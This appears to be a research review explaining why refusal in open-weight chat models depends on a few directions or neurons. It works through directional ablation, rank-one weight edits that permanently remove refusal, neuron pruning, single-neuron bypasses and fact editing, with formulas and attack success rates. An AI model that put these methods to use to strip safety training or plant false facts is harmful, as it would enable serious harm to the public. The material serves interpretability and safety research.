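# Fragile Sparse Features as an Attack Surface for Targeted Model Manipulation

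## What does it mean for a concept to be carried by a few features?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on large amounts of text, then train it again to follow instructions and to decline requests for help with serious harm. This second round shapes what the model outputs, but it does not constrain how the network organises refusal internally, as Coalson and Hong (2026) point out in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. The refusal mechanism can therefore take whatever form training happens to produce.

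In many models, refusal and a few other behaviours can depend on a tiny part of what the model computes. A person with access to that part can often suppress the behaviour while the model otherwise works much as before. This is possible because of how these models represent concepts.

### Activations and directions

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. This running total, called the residual stream, equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a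 channel through which all the layers communicate. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, so a change at a single point can affect everything downstream.

An activation of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, and one of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is a vector of length 1 in that space. The dot product x·r measures how far an activation x points along a direction r. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions to a bank of sliders, where each slider's position for a given text shows how strongly some concept is present.

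That picture rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts, or features, as directions. It grew out of work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", though even there the evidence was mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, and several models arrange numbers along a spiral when they do addition. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with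 the next.

The answer also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Simple linear classifiers, or probes, could tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62–75% of the time. When the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. "Refusal" is likewise a category that researchers define with a particular set of prompts, and a model may use different categories.

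### More features than dimensions

In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, and a language model needs to represent more concepts than that. But the number of directions that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, although these features overlap slightly.

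*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When every feature was usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, which is called interference. This does little harm because two neighbours are rarely active together.

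*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k out of m features are active at once, a vector whose width is of order k² log m is enough to store all m and let a linear probe pick out each one. For a fixed k, capacity therefore grows exponentially with width, but the width needed grows with the square of k. The paper also distinguishes the direction along which the model writes a feature from the direction along which a probe reads it, which can differ. To read a feature cleanly, the probe needs a reading direction nearly perpendicular to the writing directions of the other features. This distinction matters for manipulation because deleting a direction affects everything that later layers read from it, including the part of any other feature that overlaps with it.

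### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap and outnumber the dimensions, nobody can find them by inspecting the numbers in an activation one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train for the purpose. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum:

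x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and each d is the direction the SAE has learned for one feature. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from few features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation pushed the model's answers towards the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to the altered model, *Golden Gate Claude*, for a day. The SAEs left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became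 active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Researchers disagree about how far SAE features correspond to units the model itself uses. A broad feature in a small SAE may split into several narrow ones in a larger SAE. A specialised feature may also absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature fails to activate on inputs where it should. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, concludes that an inactive feature does not prove that the information is missing.

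However, recent evidence suggests that a large share of SAE features are more than an accident of the tool, at least in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two such models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with around 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, and 26–59% of features matched between SAEs trained on different kinds of text. They did not test chat models, where refusal behaviour is found. For now, any statement that a behaviour depends on "three features" is relative to the SAE used to count them.

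### Finding a direction and changing it

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can do without an SAE. The usual method is difference-in-means. Run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

v = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction r. For these two sets of prompts, r is the refusal direction from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024). For example, if the residual stream were only three numbers wide, with a harmful average of (4, 5, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1, 1), then v would be (3, 4, 0), its length would be 5, and r would be (0.6, 0.8, 0).

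The method's simplicity does not hurt it much. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss one benchmark for controlling the language a model answers in. Plain difference-in-means scored 84.5 on it and a version built on SAE features scored 42.3, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

There are two standard ways to use r while the model runs. Activation steering adds a multiple of it to the activation:

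x′ = x + a·r

A positive a strengthens the concept and a negative a weakens it. Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along r:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

If x = (3, 1, 2), its component along r is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 times r, which is (1.56, 2.08, 0), and leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose component along r is zero. Steering with a = −2.6 would give the same result for this x. But steering adds the same vector to every activation, while ablation subtracts each activation's own component along r. For the activation (1, 0, 2), whose component is 0.6, the same steering would leave a component of −2, while ablation would again leave zero.

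However, zero is not necessarily a neutral value. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose measuring any such intervention against the values a component takes on two matched prompts. Suppose the component along r is 2.6 for our request and 1.0 for a matched harmless prompt. The neutral point is then halfway between them, at 1.8, and ablating to zero goes well past even the harmless value. Part of a successful ablation's effect may come from this overshoot.

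The architecture also doesn't guarantee that either operation will have the expected effect. The layers add their outputs together, but each layer computes its output non-linearly, so a vector added early changes all the later outputs in ways that no simple formula predicts. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that steering methods have to be justified by their experimental results.

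### Compact and redundant behaviours

Now give the toy model a behaviour. Suppose it refuses whenever the component along r exceeds 1. For x = (3, 1, 2) that component is 2.6 and the model refuses. After ablation it is 0, for this and every other input, and the model never refuses again. A behaviour is compact if removing one or a few directions, features or neurons switches it off. (A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, with a fixed output vector of its own.)

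Suppose instead that the model refuses if *either* the component along r *or* the third number exceeds 1. Ablating r leaves the third number at 2, so the model still refuses. An attacker would have to find and remove the third axis too to stop the refusal. A behaviour is redundant if several features carry it and each can sustain it without the others.

A behaviour can be spread over several features without being redundant. Suppose the model refuses when the component along r and the third number add up to more than 4. Here they add up to 4.6, so two features carry the behaviour, but removing either one leaves 2 or 2.6 and the model no longer refuses. Coalson and Hong point out that in real models, refusal information may occupy many features, but the redundancy is not functional if losing one of them is enough to disable refusal. They use the engineering term fail-open for such a system,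 meaning that a partial failure ends in compliance.

Overlap between features can also make a backup fail. Suppose the second route to refusal reads along s = (0, 0.6, 0.8) instead of the third axis. Before ablation, the reading is 2.2. Because r and s are not perpendicular, removing r lowers the reading to about 0.95, just under the threshold of 1. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) show in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that, in a real network, intervening on one direction can disturb the effect of another even when the two are perpendicular, because later layers may mix them.

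Safety engineers have a stricter idea of redundancy for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls protections redundant when each is meant to be sufficient alone. Stacking them helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Two protections that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but the second adds nothing against a single intervention that disables both.

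The share of a behaviour that a few features carry varies. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four chat models judge simple statements true or false. A single neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a pair in each of the other three models, carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They measured this by giving those neurons the values they take on the opposite statement. That is a large share for one or two neurons in networks with billions of parameters, but nearly half of the preference remained.

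Networks also compensate for some damage without being designed to. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, led another to increase its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of response across several model families when they removed single attention heads, the units that make up such a layer. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that it is repair. In their experiments, 68 of 81 later directions responded in proportion to the change in the core neurons, and 52 of those 68 had been opposing the signal in the intact model. Removing the signal weakens that opposition, which looks like a backup starting up. If this explanation is right, the network has no backup mechanism, and it would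 be rash to rely on one for safety.

### Sparse, compact and fragile

"Sparse" describes an activation, or the code an SAE finds for it, in which few of the available features are active at once. "Compact" describes a behaviour that needs few features. "Fragile" describes a behaviour that breaks easily, but the word means little until we specify which intervention breaks the behaviour and who can perform that intervention.

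In practice, these properties don't always occur together. With 300 active features out of 34 million, the code is extremely sparse, yet a dozen of the 300 could each be enough to trigger a refusal, which would make refusal redundant. In the toy example, all three numbers in x were non-zero, so the code wasn't sparse, but the first version of the behaviour still depended on one direction. The version that needed a total above 4 was spread over two features, which made it more exposed because losing either one could disable it. A compact behaviour may also be hard to disrupt for attackers who can only enter text, if no text they can devise suppresses the crucial direction. The definitions don't settle whether sparsity itself makes a model easier to attack, which is an empirical question.

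Experiments that remove a feature need careful interpretation. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that redundant pathways can make a feature seem dispensable even when the model uses it. They also describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that had been dormant until the edit. A defender who wants to protect the mechanism needs to know which route produced the change, though an attacker need not.

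### What each kind of access allows

Most people can only send a model text, so they can affect a direction only indirectly, through the activations the model computes from that text. A jailbreak is an input, or an intervention on the model's internals, that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Coalson and Hong distinguish black-box attackers, who see only the model's replies, from white-box attackers, who can use its internal quantities to search for an effective input.

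A fine-tuning service gives customers more influence over the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The customer supplies the examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. The customer never sees the model's activations or weights, but the training can shift the weights that refusal depends on, whether or not the customer intends it. The provider can screen the examples and test the new model before releasing it.

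A steering interface lets the customer pick a feature or supply a vector and set its strength, and the provider then adds it to the activations. This gives the customer direct control over x′ = x + a·r, within the provider's limits on the choice of features and the size of a. In the Golden Gate demonstration, by contrast, Anthropic did the steering and visitors could only enter prompts.

Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so any user can record its activations, compute a difference in means, and ablate the resulting direction r throughout the network without permission. A weight edit, which changes the stored parameters directly without any training, can make the ablation permanent. Arditi and colleagues prove that an edit which stops the network from writing along r is equivalent to ablating r at run time. Unlike earlier fine-tuning attacks, the edit needs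 no examples of harmful answers.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards around the model, such as input filters and the system prompt (the standing instructions a provider places before each conversation). In one test by Arditi and colleagues, an edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt and to 79.9% without it.

### Measuring success and side effects

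Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. The rate depends on the requests and the judge as well as the attack. An early shortcut was to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". That method counts a reply with neither an apology nor useful content as a successful attack, so Arditi and colleagues added a second model to judge whether the reply is actually harmful. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the test set, the judge and the system prompt match.

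A model that refuses everything would score a perfect zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. Benchmarks such as XSTest make the test harder by using harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. An attacker's success needs a similar check, because an intervention that makes the model produce gibberish will also end its refusals. To show that a manipulation is targeted, researchers have to run ordinary tests of the model's ability before and after it.

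## What happens when one direction or a few neurons are removed?

The 2024 experiments of Arditi and colleagues made refusal the standard example of a compact behaviour. They tested whether removing one direction stops 13 open-weight chat models from refusing, and whether adding it makes them refuse. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

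### Removing and adding the refusal direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference in means at every layer and at each of the last few token positions in the prompt. They tested the resulting vectors on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, provided that the model's other outputs changed little. Because of this selection, the experiments show that each model has at least one such direction, but not that any difference in means would work. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof.

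To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, they gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. When they ablated the direction throughout the network, refusal rates collapsed, and a classifier trained to detect harmful text labeled the new answers unsafe. In 2026, Coalson and Hong repeated the removal on four models with 200 requests and found the same sharp rise in harmful answers.

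To test whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, they added the difference-in-means vector to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models then refused these too. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Adding the vector at one layer was enough, whereas the removal covered every layer. An added vector carries forward through the residual stream, but later layers can write back a component that was removed at only one layer.

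The yoga answer also leaves open what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for its effect, but they note that it could equally represent "harm" or "danger". A model that wrongly classified a question about yoga as dangerous would also refuse it. An attacker doesn't need to know which signal the direction carries, because removing either one would stop the refusal.

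### Writing the removal into the weights

The equivalence between directional ablation and a weight edit follows from a short calculation. Each part of the network that adds to the residual stream does so through a matrix W, which turns an input vector z into an output Wz. Ablating the output means subtracting its component along r:

Wz − r(rᵀWz) = (W − r(rᵀW))z

The expression in brackets on the right does not contain z, so we can compute it once and store it in place of W:

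W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Since r has length 1, rᵀr = 1, so rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)(rᵀW) = 0. The output of W′ therefore has no component along r for any input.

Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), as in the earlier example, and a matrix has columns (3, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 2). For the input z = (2, 1), the output is twice the first column plus the second, which is (7, 2, 6), and its component along r is 5.8. The edit changes the columns to (1.44, −1.08, 2) and (0.64, −0.48, 2). The output becomes (3.52, −2.64, 6), and its component along r is 0.6 × 3.52 − 0.8 × 2.64 = 0.

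The residual stream never has a component along r if every matrix that writes to it has this property, including the one that supplies each token's starting vector, and any constants the layers add are corrected in the same way. Ablating r at run time would then change nothing, so the two interventions are equivalent and the results for one hold for the other. The edited model is the same size as the original and needs no special software. Arditi and colleagues estimate the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

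The term r(rᵀW) is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of r. Each edited matrix can still write in every direction perpendicular to r, and a large model has thousands of independent directions of this kind. This helps explain how a model could lose refusal but keep its other abilities, if little else depends on r.

### How often the edited models comply

The same paper compares the edited models with other jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows:

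| Model | Unmodified | Edited, with default system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

On Qwen 7B, the edit did about as well as an attack that optimises a separate piece of text for every request, which reached 79.5%. On Llama-2 7B with its system prompt, that attack reached 34.5%, which was better than the edit.

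The Llama-2 results are the main exception to the claim that refusal depends on one direction. Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that this difference does not fully explain the gap in results. The two families may also respond differently to system prompts. The Llama-2 models could still refuse most requests without r when the prompt included safety instructions, so they must have some other way to refuse. This offers little security in an open-weight model, because users can delete the prompt.

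These are models from 2023 and early 2024. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, repeated the ablation on seven newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. On the JailbreakBench requests, the average success rate was 93.1% according to one automated judge and 91.6% according to another. The figures do not cover Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

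The method also works on mixture-of-experts models, a newer architecture that might be expected to scatter the refusal signal because a router sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) subtracted a difference-in-means vector from the activations of three such models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. They obtained success rates of 65–95% across three system-prompt settings.

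They then computed vectors from the output of one expert at a time. The best of these recovered 78% of the full effect on average when they applied it wherever in the network it worked best, but only 54% at the place where the full vector acted. The experts that the router favours for harmful requests did not reliably produce the best vectors. A single expert can therefore carry much of the refusal signal, but the residual stream as a whole carries more.

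All these models are open-weight. Whether the results extend to proprietary models is unknown from this work, since outsiders cannot record their activations.

### Side effects of removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics) before and after the edit. In the largest model of each family, scores changed by −1.4 to +1.5 points. Across all 13 models, with two further tests included, nearly every score stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original, and the exceptions were all from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. In the newer models that Kazemi and colleagues tested, ablation lowered scores by an average of 0.3 points on MMLU and 0.5 points on GSM8K.

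The edit had some effect beyond refusal. Scores fell consistently on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. The largest edited models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. Arditi and colleagues think this may be because the questions include categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. Another possibility is that the direction contributes to a wider caution about dubious claims. We can't determine from the scores which explanation is right.

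### One direction across languages

The original experiments used English prompts. If the direction were tied to English words of apology or to English descriptions of crime, removing it should leave refusals in other languages mostly intact.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this in 14 languages with machine-translated versions of the same prompts. They computed the refusal direction from English prompts, ablated it, and gave each model 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language and every model. They then ablated directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts in three models. Each direction's removal raised compliance to close to or above 90% in all the languages in which the model had previously refused reliably.

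Yoruba did not belong to that group. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B complied with 56.6% in Yoruba, and ablating the English direction raised this to about 87%. So even where refusal was weak, the refusals that did occur depended largely on the shared direction.

The geometry of the activations may explain both findings. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages are nearly parallel, which is why one can substitute for another. But in languages other than English, the models often separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly. In the toy model, which refuses when the component along r exceeds 1, a request in English might score 2.6 and its translation only 0.8, so the model would refuse only the English version. Some of the measured difference may also come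 from translation, since the researchers translated the answers back into English before judging them.

### From directions to neurons and weights

Several groups have tried to find the neurons and weights responsible for refusal. These have fixed locations in the stored model, unlike a direction, which every layer can write to.

Most of this work concerns the feed-forward part of each layer, often called the MLP. Each of its neurons computes one number, multiplies its fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Switching a neuron off removes that whole contribution. If a neuron adds (3, 1, 2), switching it off removes the 2.6 it adds along r, but also the part perpendicular to r, (1.44, −1.08, 2), which other computations may need. Directional ablation would leave the perpendicular part in place. Removing neurons is therefore less selective, and a successful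 attack has to avoid neurons that the model's general ability depends on.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, showed how much depends on this. They worked with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, and what they call a neuron is a single entry in a weight matrix. Their main method scores each weight w by

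importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the model's loss, a measure of how improbable it finds a given response. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They computed this score twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions.

The weights that score highest on refusals are a poor target because many of them matter for producing any text. When Wei and colleagues removed the top-scoring weights, Llama-2 7B stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about the same, since half of those tests offer two answers and the others mostly four.

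They therefore removed only weights that were among the most important for refusal but not among the most important for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests while its accuracy stayed above 0.5. A second method treats each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. It removes the parts that matter most for refusals, excluding whatever overlaps with the parts that matter for ordinary instructions. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 such parts had a similar effect. In one case, 71% of harmful requests succeeded under ordinary use and accuracy did not fall.

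Two details weaken the headline figure of 3%. Guessing would score about 0.375, so a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would be a substantial side effect, removing more than a third of the model's margin over guessing. The study also used stock refusal phrases to count successes, which may have inflated the count.

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a similar subtraction to units in the attention layers, in English and six other languages. Masking the safety units they found in Qwen3-8B raised the average attack success rate on one multilingual test from 15.6% to 41.5%. As a control, they masked the same number of random units, and the rate was 15.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the safety units raised the rate from 30.2% to 67.0%, compared with 31.5% for random units. The increase therefore comes from removing those particular units rather than from general damage to the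 model.

Zhang and colleagues also masked only the units that each language shares with English, fewer than 0.3% of the total. The success rate in the non-English languages rose by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model and the test. They believe these units transfer safety behavior from English to other languages. Most refusals remained, however, whereas removing the shared direction ended nearly all of them. The two results are compatible if partly different sets of units in each language write to the same direction.

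### How much of the network does refusal need?

Later studies removed far fewer units. *NeuroStrike* (2025) found that removing an average of 0.4% of MLP neurons raised attack success from 12.1% to 76.9% across a range of open models, and that removing half of those neurons raised it to 45.8%. Neurons identified from text alone also mattered when the harmful request came as an image.

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) switched off 0.1% of MLP neurons in eight Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Refusals of JailbreakBench requests fell by more than half in six of them. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 87% to 2%, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B still refused 58% of the requests. Average MMLU accuracy stayed within one point of the original. However, they counted refusals by keyword. When a language model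 graded the answers for harmfulness, scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models.

*CircuitBreak* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed the smallest sets of neurons so far. Across ten models, the sets ranged from 29 to 150 neurons (at most 0.04% of those in the MLP layers), and removing them gave success rates of 68–89%. The method takes into account that some neurons matter only once others are gone. Of twelve general-ability scores from three of the models, ten changed by no more than 1.8 points, but Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 52.5% to 39.8%. Two methods that remove far more neurons lowered that score to about 22%. Removing even very few neurons can therefore cause damage that most benchmarks don't detect.

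Some of these percentages are shares of individual weights, some of all MLP neurons, and some of the neurons in selected layers only. But the trend is too large for these differences to explain, and across the studies, disabling well under 1% of the relevant units is often enough. The exceptions are models trained to withstand such removal. After 5% of the neurons in one layer type were removed, a model defended by the method in *Mask2Shield* (2026) gave only 18 harmful answers to 313 requests.

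### Can a single neuron control refusal?

Kazemi and colleagues make the most extreme claim. In each of seven models, they found a single MLP neuron, out of hundreds of thousands or more, that they could use to bypass refusal. This worked on an average of 91.7% of JailbreakBench requests, the same rate they achieved by ablating a direction across the whole network.

They pushed the neuron past zero, away from the value it takes on harmful requests, rather than simply switching it off, so it wrote a strong opposite signal into the residual stream. Part of the effect may therefore come from what the intervention adds, as with the overshoot in directional ablation that Ahmad and colleagues describe. The experiment shows that manipulating one neuron is enough to stop refusal, but not that refusal normally depends on that neuron alone. Qwen3-14B had at least three neurons that could each stop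 refusal when manipulated this way. If one were simply removed, the others might compensate, but an attacker who can push one hard enough may still override the rest.

Forcing the neuron to a fixed value lowered MMLU by 8.8 points on average, while adjusting the intervention to each prompt lowered it by only 0.6 points. This kind of control also worked on behaviour other than refusal. In three Qwen3 models, amplifying a different neuron made the model bring up suicide in response to harmless requests, such as one for a poem about the ocean.

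The lever neurons did respond to harmful requests in the intact models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation of a single neuron distinguished harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes almost as well as a dedicated safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. The same neurons already separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base versions of four Qwen3 models, which had not yet been trained in how to answer or refuse requests.

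Herring and colleagues found something similar in the base and chat versions of their eight models. Both versions contained late-layer neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, but switching them off in the base models mostly changed the content of the answers. This comparison has a weakness, because most of the base models hardly refused anything to begin with. Together, the two studies still suggest that refusal is so compact because safety training may only have to connect an existing signal for harmful content to the act of declining, and this connection can be much smaller than the knowledge it relies on.

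### Breaking a behaviour and building it

Adding safe behaviour to a model takes more neurons than removing it. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of three 7-billion-parameter models before and after safety training. While the version without safety training wrote an answer, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with those of the safety-trained version. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety. Copying those of random neurons had no such effect.

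That is more than ten times the share that later attacks disable. The two results can both be true, because a behaviour that needs many parts to work together can fail when only a few of those parts fail. The set-up also differs from ordinary practice in that the safety training could only rescale the outputs of MLP neurons, so whatever the models learned had to show up there.

Chen and colleagues also found that the neurons that mattered for safety overlapped considerably with those that mattered for helpfulness, though not with those for reasoning. This overlap limits how cleanly safety and helpfulness can be separated. The shared neurons needed different activations for each purpose, and setting them to suit one made the other worse. A method that changes activations can exploit this difference, but one that removes neurons cannot, because it silences the shared neurons for both purposes.

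The components behind different kinds of refusal also overlap. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) looked for the parts of a network responsible for refusing each of five categories of harmful request. The average overlap between the sets for two categories was 0.57, where 1 means identical. A shared core of this size would let one intervention affect all five categories. The differences between the sets are one of several signs that a single direction does not capture everything about refusal.

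### Changing a single fact

A small edit can also change individual facts in a model. Two years before the refusal experiments, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

They first had to find where the model retrieves a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which it answers "Seattle". They then ran it with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually made it lose the answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its original value, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, brought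 back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that point came from the MLP layers.

This suggested that an MLP layer works like a lookup table. The neurons' activations for "Space Needle" form a key k, and the layer's output matrix W turns this key into a value Wk that carries information about the building. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, Meng and colleagues computed a new value v\* that leads to that answer, and changed the matrix so that the old key k\* would produce it:

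W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, with u scaled so that uᵀk\* = 1

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) times the number uᵀk. If this number is zero, the edit has no effect on that subject, and if it is 0.5, the subject gets half the change. Meng and colleagues chose u to keep the number small for keys that occur in ordinary text, but it cannot be zero for every subject when there are more subjects than dimensions.

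The factual edit, like the refusal edit, is a rank-one change to a matrix. It should be easier to confine because it changes the output mainly for one input, whereas the refusal edit blocks one direction of the output for every input. On the direct test, across 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the original model.

It is harder to measure how much else the edits change, because the usual tests are unreliable. Researchers commonly ask the edited model about unrelated facts and compare its answers with a fixed answer key. Even before editing, GPT-2 XL got only 24.2% of these right, which leaves little room to detect damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the same kind of test with Llama-3-8B and found that the model's own answers matched the key on only about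 33% of the questions. A common score checks the answer one token at a time while showing the model the correct tokens so far. This can give away the rest of the answer, since "Institute of Technology" is easy to guess after "Massachusetts" without reading the question. The score was 40.6% on the questions where the model's own answers matched the key and 37.6% on the rest, so it hardly separated the two groups.

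Another common test has the opposite fault, because it checks only whether the model still prefers the old answer to the new one for related subjects. Suppose an edit changes one person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For a colleague who still works at the Illinois institute, the model passes as long as it ranks Illinois above Massachusetts, even if it now prefers some third employer. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can score well on such tests even when an edit has altered its other knowledge. They propose comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which requires no answer key.

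An edit to one fact can also fail to update the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of these ripple effects in which edited models failed to make such updates, although larger models did better.

The same measurement problem applies to the refusal edit. MMLU and GSM8K compare answers with a fixed key, so scores can stay stable even if the model's other outputs change in many ways. Arditi and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring how well the altered models predicted ordinary text and text written by the original models. By that measure, directional ablation disturbed the models less than steering with the same direction did.

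## Is refusal carried by one direction or by many?

Deleting a single direction stops most refusals in most of the chat models tested, which makes refusal look one-dimensional. Other experiments have found many more directions that affect it. Some are at right angles to the original, some affect refusals of only one kind of request, and some have no effect until others are deleted. The findings often differ because researchers are counting different things.

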